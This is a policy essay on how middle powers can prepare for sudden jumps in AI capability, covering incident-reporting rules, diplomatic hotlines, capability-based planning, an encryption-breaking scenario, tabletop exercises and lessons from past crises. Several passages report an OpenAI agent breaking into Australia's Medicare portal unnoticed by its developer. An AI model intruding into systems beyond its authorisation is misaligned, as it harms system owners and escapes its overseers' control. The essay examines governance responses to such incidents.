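In April 1986, Swedish monitors detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites the nuclear safety norms that followed as evidence that durable rules usually come after a failure. Five months after the disaster, states adopted a convention that requires each country to report the time, place and nature of an accident and to keep a contact point open at all hours. Countries may share information in confidence.

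But the country where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it could matter to other countries. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source, and no state reported a release. The levels in the rest of Europe were too low to harm health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the material came from Russia.

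The health rule gives a state 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO, so a government can take three days and still comply. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a state to verify them, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the local health authority's website. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January.

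South Africa reported the Omicron variant quickly in November 2021, and Britain and other countries halted flights from the region within days. This gave governments a reason to delay reporting the next variant they found.

The EU rule puts the duty on companies, so there is no record of states failing to comply with it. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

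Even so, the Medicare breach might not have qualified as a serious incident if it had happened in Europe. The Act defines a serious incident by harm such as death, damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights, and OpenAI's model took no patient records. The Act's exemption for research before a model goes on sale might also have applied. And because companies report to European authorities, a country outside the EU would depend on those authorities to pass the warning on.

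A five-day limit running from 12 August would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's email. It would not have covered the weeks before 12 August, when the company did not know what its own agent had done, so a deadline also needs a duty to monitor agents that have internet access. OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring and restricted network access. On the Australian side, the cheapest improvement would have been a permanent contact point like the nuclear convention's, which would have saved the day and a half before anyone read the message.

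### A hotline between two capitals

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. A direct line could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, and a war between them would hurt every middle power. But a bilateral channel gives other countries no right to a warning, and when an American company's agent breaks into an Australian portal, the incident doesn't involve China. The channel also connects governments, but in the Medicare breach a company, OpenAI, had the facts.

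Middle powers also needed a fast way to reach Moscow during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, France arranged its own line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain did the same in 1967. A hotline only helps if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

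Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend building backchannels, which are discreet lines of communication for when formal diplomacy is too slow or blocked, and networks of experts who can call each other directly. Chatham House suggested in June that Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom could host such channels in an AI-cyber crisis, and considered them essential if talks between the United States and China stalled. The channel announced in September makes these backchannels less urgent, though it could stall too.

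Each candidate has a different weakness. Switzerland has carried messages between the United States and Iran for decades, but it is not a member of the network of AI testing bodies. Singapore is a member and has good relations with both the United States and China, but its technical staff is much smaller than Britain's. Britain has the most experienced testers, but China may not trust a close intelligence ally of the United States. Switzerland or Singapore could host the talks while British and other experts help establish what a model did. Third countries would gain most if the host could also warn states outside the talks, and the two powers would have to agree to that before a crisis.

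### False alarms, leaks and silence

Companies that must report within 24 hours will report some break-ins that turn out to be ordinary web traffic, and fraudsters may pose as companies. Services Australia was right to check OpenAI's claim, but it could have phoned the company at the same time. Companies can label reports with terms such as "suspected" or "confirmed" and give a date for the next update, and the recipient can match its response to the label. A suspected breach might justify saving the server's logs and changing passwords, but not a press conference.

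A correct warning can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews.

Leaks are dangerous while a flaw is unfixed, because attackers can read the warning too. Cyber agencies already mark documents with colours that show how widely the recipient may share them. Governments and developers could use the same labels for AI incidents and agree that neither will go public until the affected systems are safe or a set deadline passes. The tabled messages show that Australian staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, a concern that an agreed date would have settled.

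The hardest problem is getting developers to report breaches. A developer that reports one faces bad publicity and perhaps prosecution, while one that says nothing may never be found out. Suppose a company loses 10, in any unit, by admitting a breach, and there is a 10% chance that someone else will discover it. If discovery brings the same loss plus a penalty for concealment, the company does better on average by reporting only when the penalty is above 90. If the chance of discovery rises to 50%, a penalty above 10 is enough. If a promise of confidentiality also halves the loss from admitting a breach, but not the loss from being caught, any penalty is enough.

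This suggests combining penalties with better detection and some protection for companies that report promptly. Outside inspectors, protected whistleblowers and mandatory logs of what AI agents do could all improve detection. Australian law already limits how officials may use information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack on itself, and parliament could extend similar protection to a developer that reports that its model attacked someone else.

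Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the Australian review also requested options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence might make developers more careful, but it could discourage them from reporting incidents early, since their reports would give prosecutors evidence. Courts could avoid this by treating a prompt report as a reason for leniency.

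In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI proposes to develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. It is setting up a taskforce of local experts, none of them OpenAI employees, to suggest reporting rules by the end of the year. OpenAI knows better than any official what its logs can show, but it would be subject to the rules, so the government should set the reporting deadline and the penalties itself.

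## What can be planned and rehearsed before a jump?

Once a warning reaches the right official, the response depends on what the government has already prepared. Most governments choose what to prepare for by ranking risks. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, ranks them by likelihood and impact. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead and any risk that assessors expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

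Both limits work poorly for AI. Some protections take more than two years to build, so a government that waits until a danger falls within the time horizon may start too late. Officials also need to estimate how likely a danger is before they can apply the likelihood floor, and experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude.

Ranking threats can fail even when it picks the right kind. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus like COVID-19 that people could spread without symptoms. Even the most likely emergency may also have a low probability. If the most likely of twenty AI emergencies has a 15% chance of being the next one, a government that prepares only for that one has an 85% chance of preparing for the wrong emergency.

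Planners have begun to consider a wider range of futures. Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes scenarios from the Government Office for Science. Clingendael's *From plausible tomorrows to prompt action on AI* (2025) combines two uncertainties into four scenarios for the Netherlands. Such work discourages officials from planning for only one future, but it doesn't specify which staff a department should hire or which orders it should draft. Britain also assessed 23 of its emergency response capabilities in 2026, though Mengesha and colleagues point out that the exercise had no set of AI scenarios.

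### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do across many scenarios. American emergency planners used it in the 2000s to draw up a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the list. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this bias by deciding how their scenarios should differ before they collect them.

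The scenarios cover four classes of threat, which are loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Each class has three yes-or-no dimensions. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors hold the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The researchers look for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations, preferring the more severe if several fit. This would give 32 scenarios across the four classes, but the paper reports both 28 and 29 for the pilot.

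A capability is an action on a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. The researchers list 65. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, raters answer three questions:

- Does the scenario call for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then rate its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3, giving their reasons before the scores. A decision rule uses these ratings to set priorities, based on the share of scenarios in which a capability passes.

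| Rule | A capability passes if | Suits a government that |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects | Wants something useful whatever happens |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | Can afford only a few tools |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort | Worries about misusing its own powers |
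| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute | Fears that one gap could ruin the response |
| Worst case | It is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human existence | Wants insurance against the worst |

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start coordinating before settling how likely the danger is or how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions passed in one of 28 scenarios (4%) and containing a model in use passed in nine (32%). Coordination therefore seems useful in almost all cases but rarely sufficient to stop a crisis.

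The rating method also makes coordination look more effective than it is. Raters assume that the capabilities needed later in the response already exist, so they judge a crisis meeting as if its members had effective tools to use afterwards. Middle powers often lack those tools because the models and data centres they would need to contain are in other countries.

A competent government could improvise only one of the 13 rated capabilities in most cases. The share of capabilities that a scenario called for but nobody could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was lower for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions can do more. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 capabilities at once, so a government with ten of them might still fail.

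These figures are only illustrative. The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities itself, each at most twice, instead of using a large expert panel. A full exercise would pair all 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, and each of the 1,820 pairings would need several raters. Every scenario also counts equally, so the choice of scenarios influences the ranking. The pilot shows that a small team can turn a long list of fears into a list of capabilities to build. A government would then have to check which of those capabilities it already has.

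### If AI made a common encryption key breakable

RSA encryption protects much of online banking and messaging. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large public number. In September 2026, researchers using AI agents broke the public record for this twice in 16 days. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that they reached 862 bits and then 896, up from 829. The 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 years of processor time spread over many machines, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

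By the usual formula for the best publicly known method, a 1024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much work to break as an 896-bit key, which a large data centre could manage. A 2048-bit key, the length many banks and government websites use, takes tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit key. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's agents made 1024-bit keys easier to attack in November but left 2048-bit keys secure.

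Suppose an American company's agents discover a method that lets anyone with a large data centre break a 2048-bit key within a month. On the pilot's dimensions, few actors have the capability, nobody intends harm, and people decide what to do with the result. If an open-weight model could find the same method, talks with one developer would achieve little, and replacing keys would become more urgent.

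The developer would detect the problem first. A middle power might notice forged digital signatures, but only after an attack, and decrypting copied messages may leave no trace. The middle power would therefore depend on a warning from the developer or from Washington.

Part of this scenario has since come true. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and did not name the affected systems. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and mentioned no other government. A few days before the statement, British and Australian agencies had joined an American call for a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography (Kovacs, 2026), which suggests that Washington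 had told at least two allies something in advance.

It is less obvious which institution should be responsible for the problem. An AI security institute can test the model but may employ no cryptographers, and a bank regulator has no authority over hospitals. The national cyber agency is probably the best choice, because it understands encryption and already advises every sector. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand.

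That agency, or a minister acting on its advice, would need the power to make departments and operators of critical services replace their keys. Someone must also decide whether contracts and identity documents remain valid if attackers can forge the signatures on them. Government lawyers can check both points now.

The slowest part is the technical work. Each organisation needs a list of where it uses RSA, software that can accept another method, and suppliers who will make the change. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers as well. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical ones earlier. If these companies need months, a hospital network can't do it in a week. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) reports that Britain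 still advises organisations to aim to complete the most important steps by 1 January 2031. On the pilot's scales, replacing encryption would probably rate as necessary and effective but impossible to improvise.

New keys don't protect messages an attacker has already copied. Some data collected today could still cause damage if decrypted a decade from now (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). A ministry therefore also needs to know which of its old secrets would still do damage if exposed.

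The post-quantum standards replacing RSA could also prove weak. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the main post-quantum standards, including a new theoretical attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against current standards than earlier attacks do. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum standards, but to build systems that let them replace any one method quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness. It is a no-regret capability because it helps whether RSA or its successor turns out to be weak.

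### Wording a trigger

A plan does little good while officials argue about whether to use it. A trigger can settle that argument in advance if it specifies an observable fact, the person who certifies it, the action that follows and a deadline. "If AI threatens encryption, ministers will respond" leaves all of this open. A better version might be: "If the head of the cyber agency confirms a practical attack on 2048-bit RSA, departments begin replacing keys on their most sensitive systems within 48 hours." The order could lapse after 60 days unless ministers renew it.

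Triggers can also start smaller actions on weaker evidence. *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), from the newsletter tracker America 2.0, sorts the evidence into four grades. The table pairs these grades with possible government actions.

| Grade | Evidence | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Rumour only | Ask developers and allied agencies; tell the public what officials know |
| Mixed | A published method or company statement that nobody outside has checked | Update the list of affected systems; put staff and suppliers on standby |
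| Credible | Outside cryptographers have checked the method, or someone can repeat it on a substantial key | Replace keys on the most sensitive systems |
| Confirmed | Full-size keys broken in a way others can repeat | Replace keys everywhere; suspend services that can't switch |

Certification takes time. On 16 November, Anthropic shared its lattice results with several cryptographers, who published their assessment two weeks later. Meanwhile, Martin reports, false claims that someone had broken RSA spread on social media. The weaknesses announced in December are even harder to check because Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their methods, so a government that insisted on public confirmation might never act.

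A middle power could let a formal warning from an allied cyber agency trigger the steps that are easy to reverse, and require confidential checks by its own experts before the expensive ones. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms create pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

Agreement is harder when several governments have to act together. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing once they were unsure where the dangerous threshold lay, even though they preferred to cooperate. Suppose ten countries must spend 100 between them to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50. If everyone knows the total and nine have each paid 10, the tenth avoids a loss of 50 by paying 10. If the total is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, the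 tenth payment only raises the chance of success from 40% to 50%. The country would be paying 10 for an expected benefit of 5, so it keeps its money, and the same reasoning applies to the other nine.

Mengesha proposes a registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies file their plans in advance. Each would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. They wouldn't have to agree on when to act, but each could see what the others intended and where the plans left gaps. Companies have reason to resist, since a vague plan keeps their options open. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with public contracts or computing power, and requiring bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act. A middle power could start with its own agencies and electricity companies, because it has more authority over them than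 over a foreign developer.

### Documents drafted in advance

Governments can also write agreements before they have the political support to adopt them. The usual example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Wilkinson and colleagues write that a US-led draft had been ready for years, so countries could agree relatively quickly once the politics changed. For AI, they recommend drafts that fix the main obligations and wording, leave parts that governments can adapt to the crisis, and use existing enforcement bodies. Using AI to design a biological weapon, for example, could then breach an agreed "red line" and trigger a procedure for reporting threats.

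The Kigali Amendment was an easier case than AI will be. Its drafters were amending a treaty that already had members, meetings and a record of success, and no emergency forced them to hurry. The draft also went unused until governments wanted it, so preparation shortened only the last stage.

National documents may be a better place to start, because one government can approve them alone. South Korea's financial regulator decided to let banks use outside AI models for security work 45 days after Claude Mythos Preview was announced. A permission letter drafted in advance, with the firms' names and the expiry date left blank, could have saved some of that time.

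In February 2026, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, proposed a national AI crisis plan for Australia in The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026). They wrote that China was the only country with such a plan, having listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its emergency plan of February 2025. Australia intended to use its existing crisis framework, in which the nearest category is a cyber incident, meaning damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI model that teaches someone to make a biological weapon causes no such damage, so officials could argue about who was in charge.

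Grundy and Sadler wanted the framework to cover AI explicitly. Under their plan, developers, data centre operators and safety experts would meet the emergency services before a crisis. The plan would also set out who can authorise steps such as restricting access to a model, rolling back an AI service or isolating affected systems, and what would stop working if they did.

In the Medicare breach four months later, the proposed introductions and shared contact list would have helped more than the new category, since OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox. The breach was an unauthorised intrusion, which the cyber category already covered, so a new category alone would have changed little.

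### Rehearsing with officials

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) is the most detailed public account of middle-power exercises. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, developed sessions for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the government lost its leverage.

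Without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not decide which systems to protect first, because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and restraining the company meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong model. Participants found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help.

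Canada held a broader exercise in spring 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of scenarios with the think tank CIGI for people from government, academia and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately start assessing and addressing the most challenging scenarios, but calls its findings preliminary.

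The United States has held more of these exercises. In RAND's American series, participants play the senior officials who recommend a response to the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions, with 119 participants, on a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants in another scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan before the crisis.

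Exercises are a good way to expose practical gaps. If two ministries both think they are in charge, or neither does, an afternoon's discussion will probably reveal it. Participants also get to know the people they would have to call in a real jump.

These exercises are much weaker evidence about what will happen or what would work. The designers' choice of scenario shapes the findings. Officials who are told that nobody can independently test a model will naturally ask for independent testers. All three European groups faced the same fictional crisis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had faced different ones. FlowGPT's developer also depended on the participants' own government for support, whereas in June 2026 the developer was American and acting on the US government's orders. A group that handled FlowGPT well might have had little idea what to do that weekend.

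A discussion cannot show whether a real company would answer the phone or a real bank could replace its cryptographic keys, but a timed drill can test some of this. An agency could send a mock warning to its public address for security reports in the middle of the night and record how long it takes to reach someone who can act. It could also ask one department to change the encryption on a live but unimportant service and record how many days that takes.

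## What do bank failures, cyberattacks and pandemics show about preparation?

Exercises and draft plans cost money long before anyone can tell whether they help. No government has faced enough jumps in AI capability to measure the benefit, so advocates of preparation rely on evidence from other fields. Wilkinson and colleagues make the fullest case in their March 2026 report for Chatham House, written a month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. They expect a crisis to open the way to binding international rules on AI, but mostly by speeding up the use of existing institutions, because crises rarely create new ones. Countries that have prepared nothing will then have to accept what others design.

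In their account, four factors decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- Framing: whether people see an isolated failure or a shared danger that justifies exceptional measures.
- Legitimate authority: whether somebody can decide quickly and others accept the decision.
- Existing pathways: whether laws, forums or emergency procedures can turn the decision into action.
- Aligned incentives: whether enough of the important players want to keep the reforms once attention has moved on.

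All four are plausible, but they are easier to recognise after a crisis than to measure before one. For example, an authority tends to look legitimate once its decisions have worked.

### Three crises and what was already in place

The financial crisis of 2007–08 fits the argument best. After the American market for risky mortgages collapsed, more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared and credit markets froze. Central banks and finance ministries already had expert staff, data on the banks and many of the powers they needed, so they could lend emergency money, guarantee banks and bail some of them out. The reforms that followed included the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States, the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, and the Financial Stability Board. Regulators also began to score the world's most important banks. A score above a set threshold now automatically brings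 closer supervision and higher capital requirements, a kind of trigger that AI policy mostly lacks.

Chatham House notes that lower-income countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in these rules, because advanced economies dominated the institutions that wrote them. Middle powers in the G20, such as South Korea and Australia, were at least represented.

However, the same regulators had supervised the banks before the crash, so the case shows that existing institutions helped with the rescue, but not that they could prevent the crisis. It is also unclear which institutions count as existing. The G20's finance ministers had met since 1999, but its leaders first met in November 2008, because of the crisis. If an old forum with a new role counts as an existing institution, few crises could contradict the claim.

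WannaCry was a smaller and more technical emergency, and the closest of the three to what governments feared from Mythos Preview. In May 2017 this malicious program infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, encrypting files and displaying a ransom demand in bitcoin. Chatham House puts the cost at £92 million for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and about $8 billion worldwide. The program exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier.

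Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was only months old, but its technical reputation allowed it to coordinate the response with private companies. Some NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, still shut down their own systems as a precaution because they had not heard from the centre early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading.

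After WannaCry, Britain centralised its response to cyber crises. Little changed internationally, because no institution had authority over the problem. Governments therefore wrote few new rules that could exclude anyone, and the other countries WannaCry had hit gained little new protection. A capable national agency clearly helped, but installing the patch in March or April would have helped far more, and hospitals could have done that without a new institution.

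COVID-19 complicates the simple argument for preparation, because an international institution with a legal framework already existed. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020 under the International Health Regulations. According to Chatham House, governments chose their own responses, from largely voluntary measures in Sweden to mandatory quarantine in China, because the WHO could not enforce anything and had already grown weaker. The official death toll is more than 7 million. Estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

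The main international reform, the Pandemic Agreement, has no binding guidance on fair access to vaccines or on long-term funding. Poorer countries had waited longest for vaccines. They could join the negotiations, as could every WHO member, but the agreement does not guarantee them earlier access in the next pandemic.

An institution must therefore have the authority to act, not merely exist. The international network of AI testing bodies has less authority than the WHO had in 2020, since the WHO could at least declare an emergency and ask a government for information.

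### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

Case studies can show how preparation might help, but not how much. COVID-19 allows a better test because it reached almost every country within months of the first detailed attempt to score them all on outbreak readiness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the scores as the Global Health Security Index in late 2019. It gives each of 195 countries an overall score out of 100, based on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and wider risks such as ineffective government.

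The United States ranked first for pandemic preparedness and the United Kingdom second. *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021) points out that two years later the United States had the world's highest death toll. The United Kingdom had seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had suggested would be a "good outcome".

An early statistical test was just as discouraging. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. It averaged the four ranks and compared the result with the index. The correlation was −0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1, so countries with better preparedness ranks tended to perform worse. But the data were poor. Recovery figures, which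 made up a quarter of each country's result, ranged from 0.35% of cases in the Netherlands to an impossible 124% in New Zealand.

*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most tests published up to that point had found that the index failed. Many of those tests ended too early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major EU countries and the United Kingdom at several dates. Early on, higher scores went with more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55). One possible reason is that the virus reached rich, well-connected countries first.

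Poor records and differences in age also distort the comparison. A country that tests few people reports few COVID-19 deaths, and a country with a young population has fewer deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for these problems one at a time, holding income constant. In the first 300 days after a country's first case, each extra 10% on the index was associated with 3% more reported deaths. This became 7% fewer deaths after correcting for missing data, and 10% fewer after also correcting for age. The plausible range for the last figure runs from no difference to almost 20% fewer deaths.

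Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made both kinds of correction for 183 countries over 2020 and 2021 in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used American COVID-19 death rates for each age group to calculate how many people in another country would have died at those rates, then divided the country's estimated excess deaths by that number. If American rates implied 10,000 deaths and the country had 18,000, its ratio would be 1.8, about the world average. After they allowed for income, an index score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, or about 12% of that average.

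That result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from the WHO or The Economist, the relationship disappeared. For countries with low scores, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Death records in much of Africa and Asia are so incomplete that all three sources fill the gaps with statistical models. Three of the researchers also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, although the study includes the results that did not support the index.

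Higher index scores do not always go with better outcomes in corrected data, either. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used estimates from the same institute for 177 countries up to September 2021, and adjusted for factors such as age, income, season and altitude. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust was more clearly linked to lower infection rates. If that link is causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented 13%.

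Geography may explain part of the disagreement. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, analysed 47 islands and 142 other jurisdictions separately, controlling for income and corruption. Among the non-islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its index score were 10 points higher. Among the islands, the score did not predict excess deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere, probably because many of them could close their borders regardless of how good their laboratories were.

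The newest study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging for richer middle powers. It covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in the first two years, but largely because advanced economies had both. Within the advanced and emerging groups, the relationship was not statistically significant in most years. Both groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

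Together, these studies suggest that the early claim that preparation backfired was wrong. They support a modest benefit from whatever the index measures, but much of that benefit may come from being a rich and well-run country.

For a government deciding what to build, the index's components are more useful than its total score. The table shows how much lower the death ratio was in Ledesma and colleagues' study for each extra 5 points on a component, after adjusting for income. If a range includes zero, the data are consistent with there being no link.

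| Component of the index | Change in death ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.17 | −0.30 to −0.04 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |
| Emergency planning | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.00 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.06 | −0.16 to 0.04 |

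Emergency planning has a weak link with lower mortality. The estimated link for exercises is larger but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Because the index uses only public information, a government that rehearsed in secret may have received no credit for it. Government effectiveness, the ability to make and carry out policies, has the strongest link of the six. It belongs to the index's "risk environment" category, the only category still linked with lower mortality when the WHO's and The Economist's estimates are used instead.

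The GHS Index's *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic* accepts that capacity does not automatically protect a country, and that success also depends on political will, flexibility and public trust in official advice. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* questions whether poor predictions make such scores invalid as measures of preparedness. A score can still show a health minister that the country has too few laboratories, even if it reveals little about how ministers will behave in an emergency. But a minister shouldn't treat a high score as a forecast, and the same applies to any future ranking of countries' readiness for AI.

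### South Korea and Britain

The 2019 Global Health Security Index rated Britain better prepared than South Korea, with scores of 77.9 and 70.2, and ranked Britain first in the world for rapid response. But by 15 May 2020, Britain had 495 COVID-19 deaths per million people and South Korea had five, according to the data in Abbey and colleagues.

South Korea had learned from its failures in handling MERS, a respiratory disease caused by another coronavirus. A traveller brought MERS into the country in 2015, and it spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government was slow to name the affected hospitals, which angered the public. Afterwards, South Korea let regulators approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency and gave health officials wider powers to trace contacts through phone and payment records. In January 2020 officials asked companies to develop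 tests for COVID-19, and regulators approved the first one on 4 February.

Britain's 2011 influenza strategy was to treat the sick and limit disruption, because officials assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. In October 2016, officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which began with the imaginary virus already widespread. The exercise exposed weaknesses in hospitals and social care but gave officials no practice in containing an outbreak with mass testing and contact tracing. In March 2020, Britain stopped most testing and tracing outside hospitals as cases exceeded its capacity.

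By mid-May, Britain had tested more people for its size than South Korea, at 24.5 per thousand against 14.2, but South Korea had tested earlier. It had carried out roughly 66 tests for every confirmed case and Britain about seven, although the two countries counted tests differently. A large testing programme that starts after the virus has spread can't do what a small early one can.

Some of South Korea's success was luck. It had prepared for a repeat of its MERS outbreak, and the next pandemic happened to be caused by another coronavirus. If the pandemic had been influenza, Britain's plans would have looked much better. South Korea also has no open land border, which made arrivals easier to control. Britain had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016, in Exercise Alice, so its officials had at least considered a coronavirus, but the exercise did not leave Britain with enough capacity to test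 and trace people on a large scale.

The choice of strategy mattered too. In *The great divide*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) report that jurisdictions which explicitly tried to keep Covid-19 out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than normal in 2020–21, while other jurisdictions had 166.5 more. Places that could realistically keep the virus out differed from the rest in other ways, so strategy probably does not explain the whole gap.

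South Korea's fast approval of tests would have worked for almost any new virus, unlike a stockpile of influenza drugs. For AI, the nearest equivalent to fast test approval is a standing power that works even if the government has not predicted the threat, such as a regulator's authority to let banks run an outside model within days.

### How much carries over to AI

All three crises did visible damage. A jump in AI capability may do no damage, or damage that no one notices at the time, as when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Ministers will then struggle to frame the event as a crisis, and the opening for reform that Wilkinson and colleagues expect may never appear. Researchers will also have little to measure. They still disagree about preparedness for COVID-19 even though they have mortality estimates for more than 180 countries, and AI policy has no comparable measure.

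A government could create a rough measure of preparedness by recording how long hospitals and water companies now take to install an urgent patch, then repeating the measurement after it changes its procedures. This would not capture every danger from AI, but it would give better evidence than a count of plans and committees.

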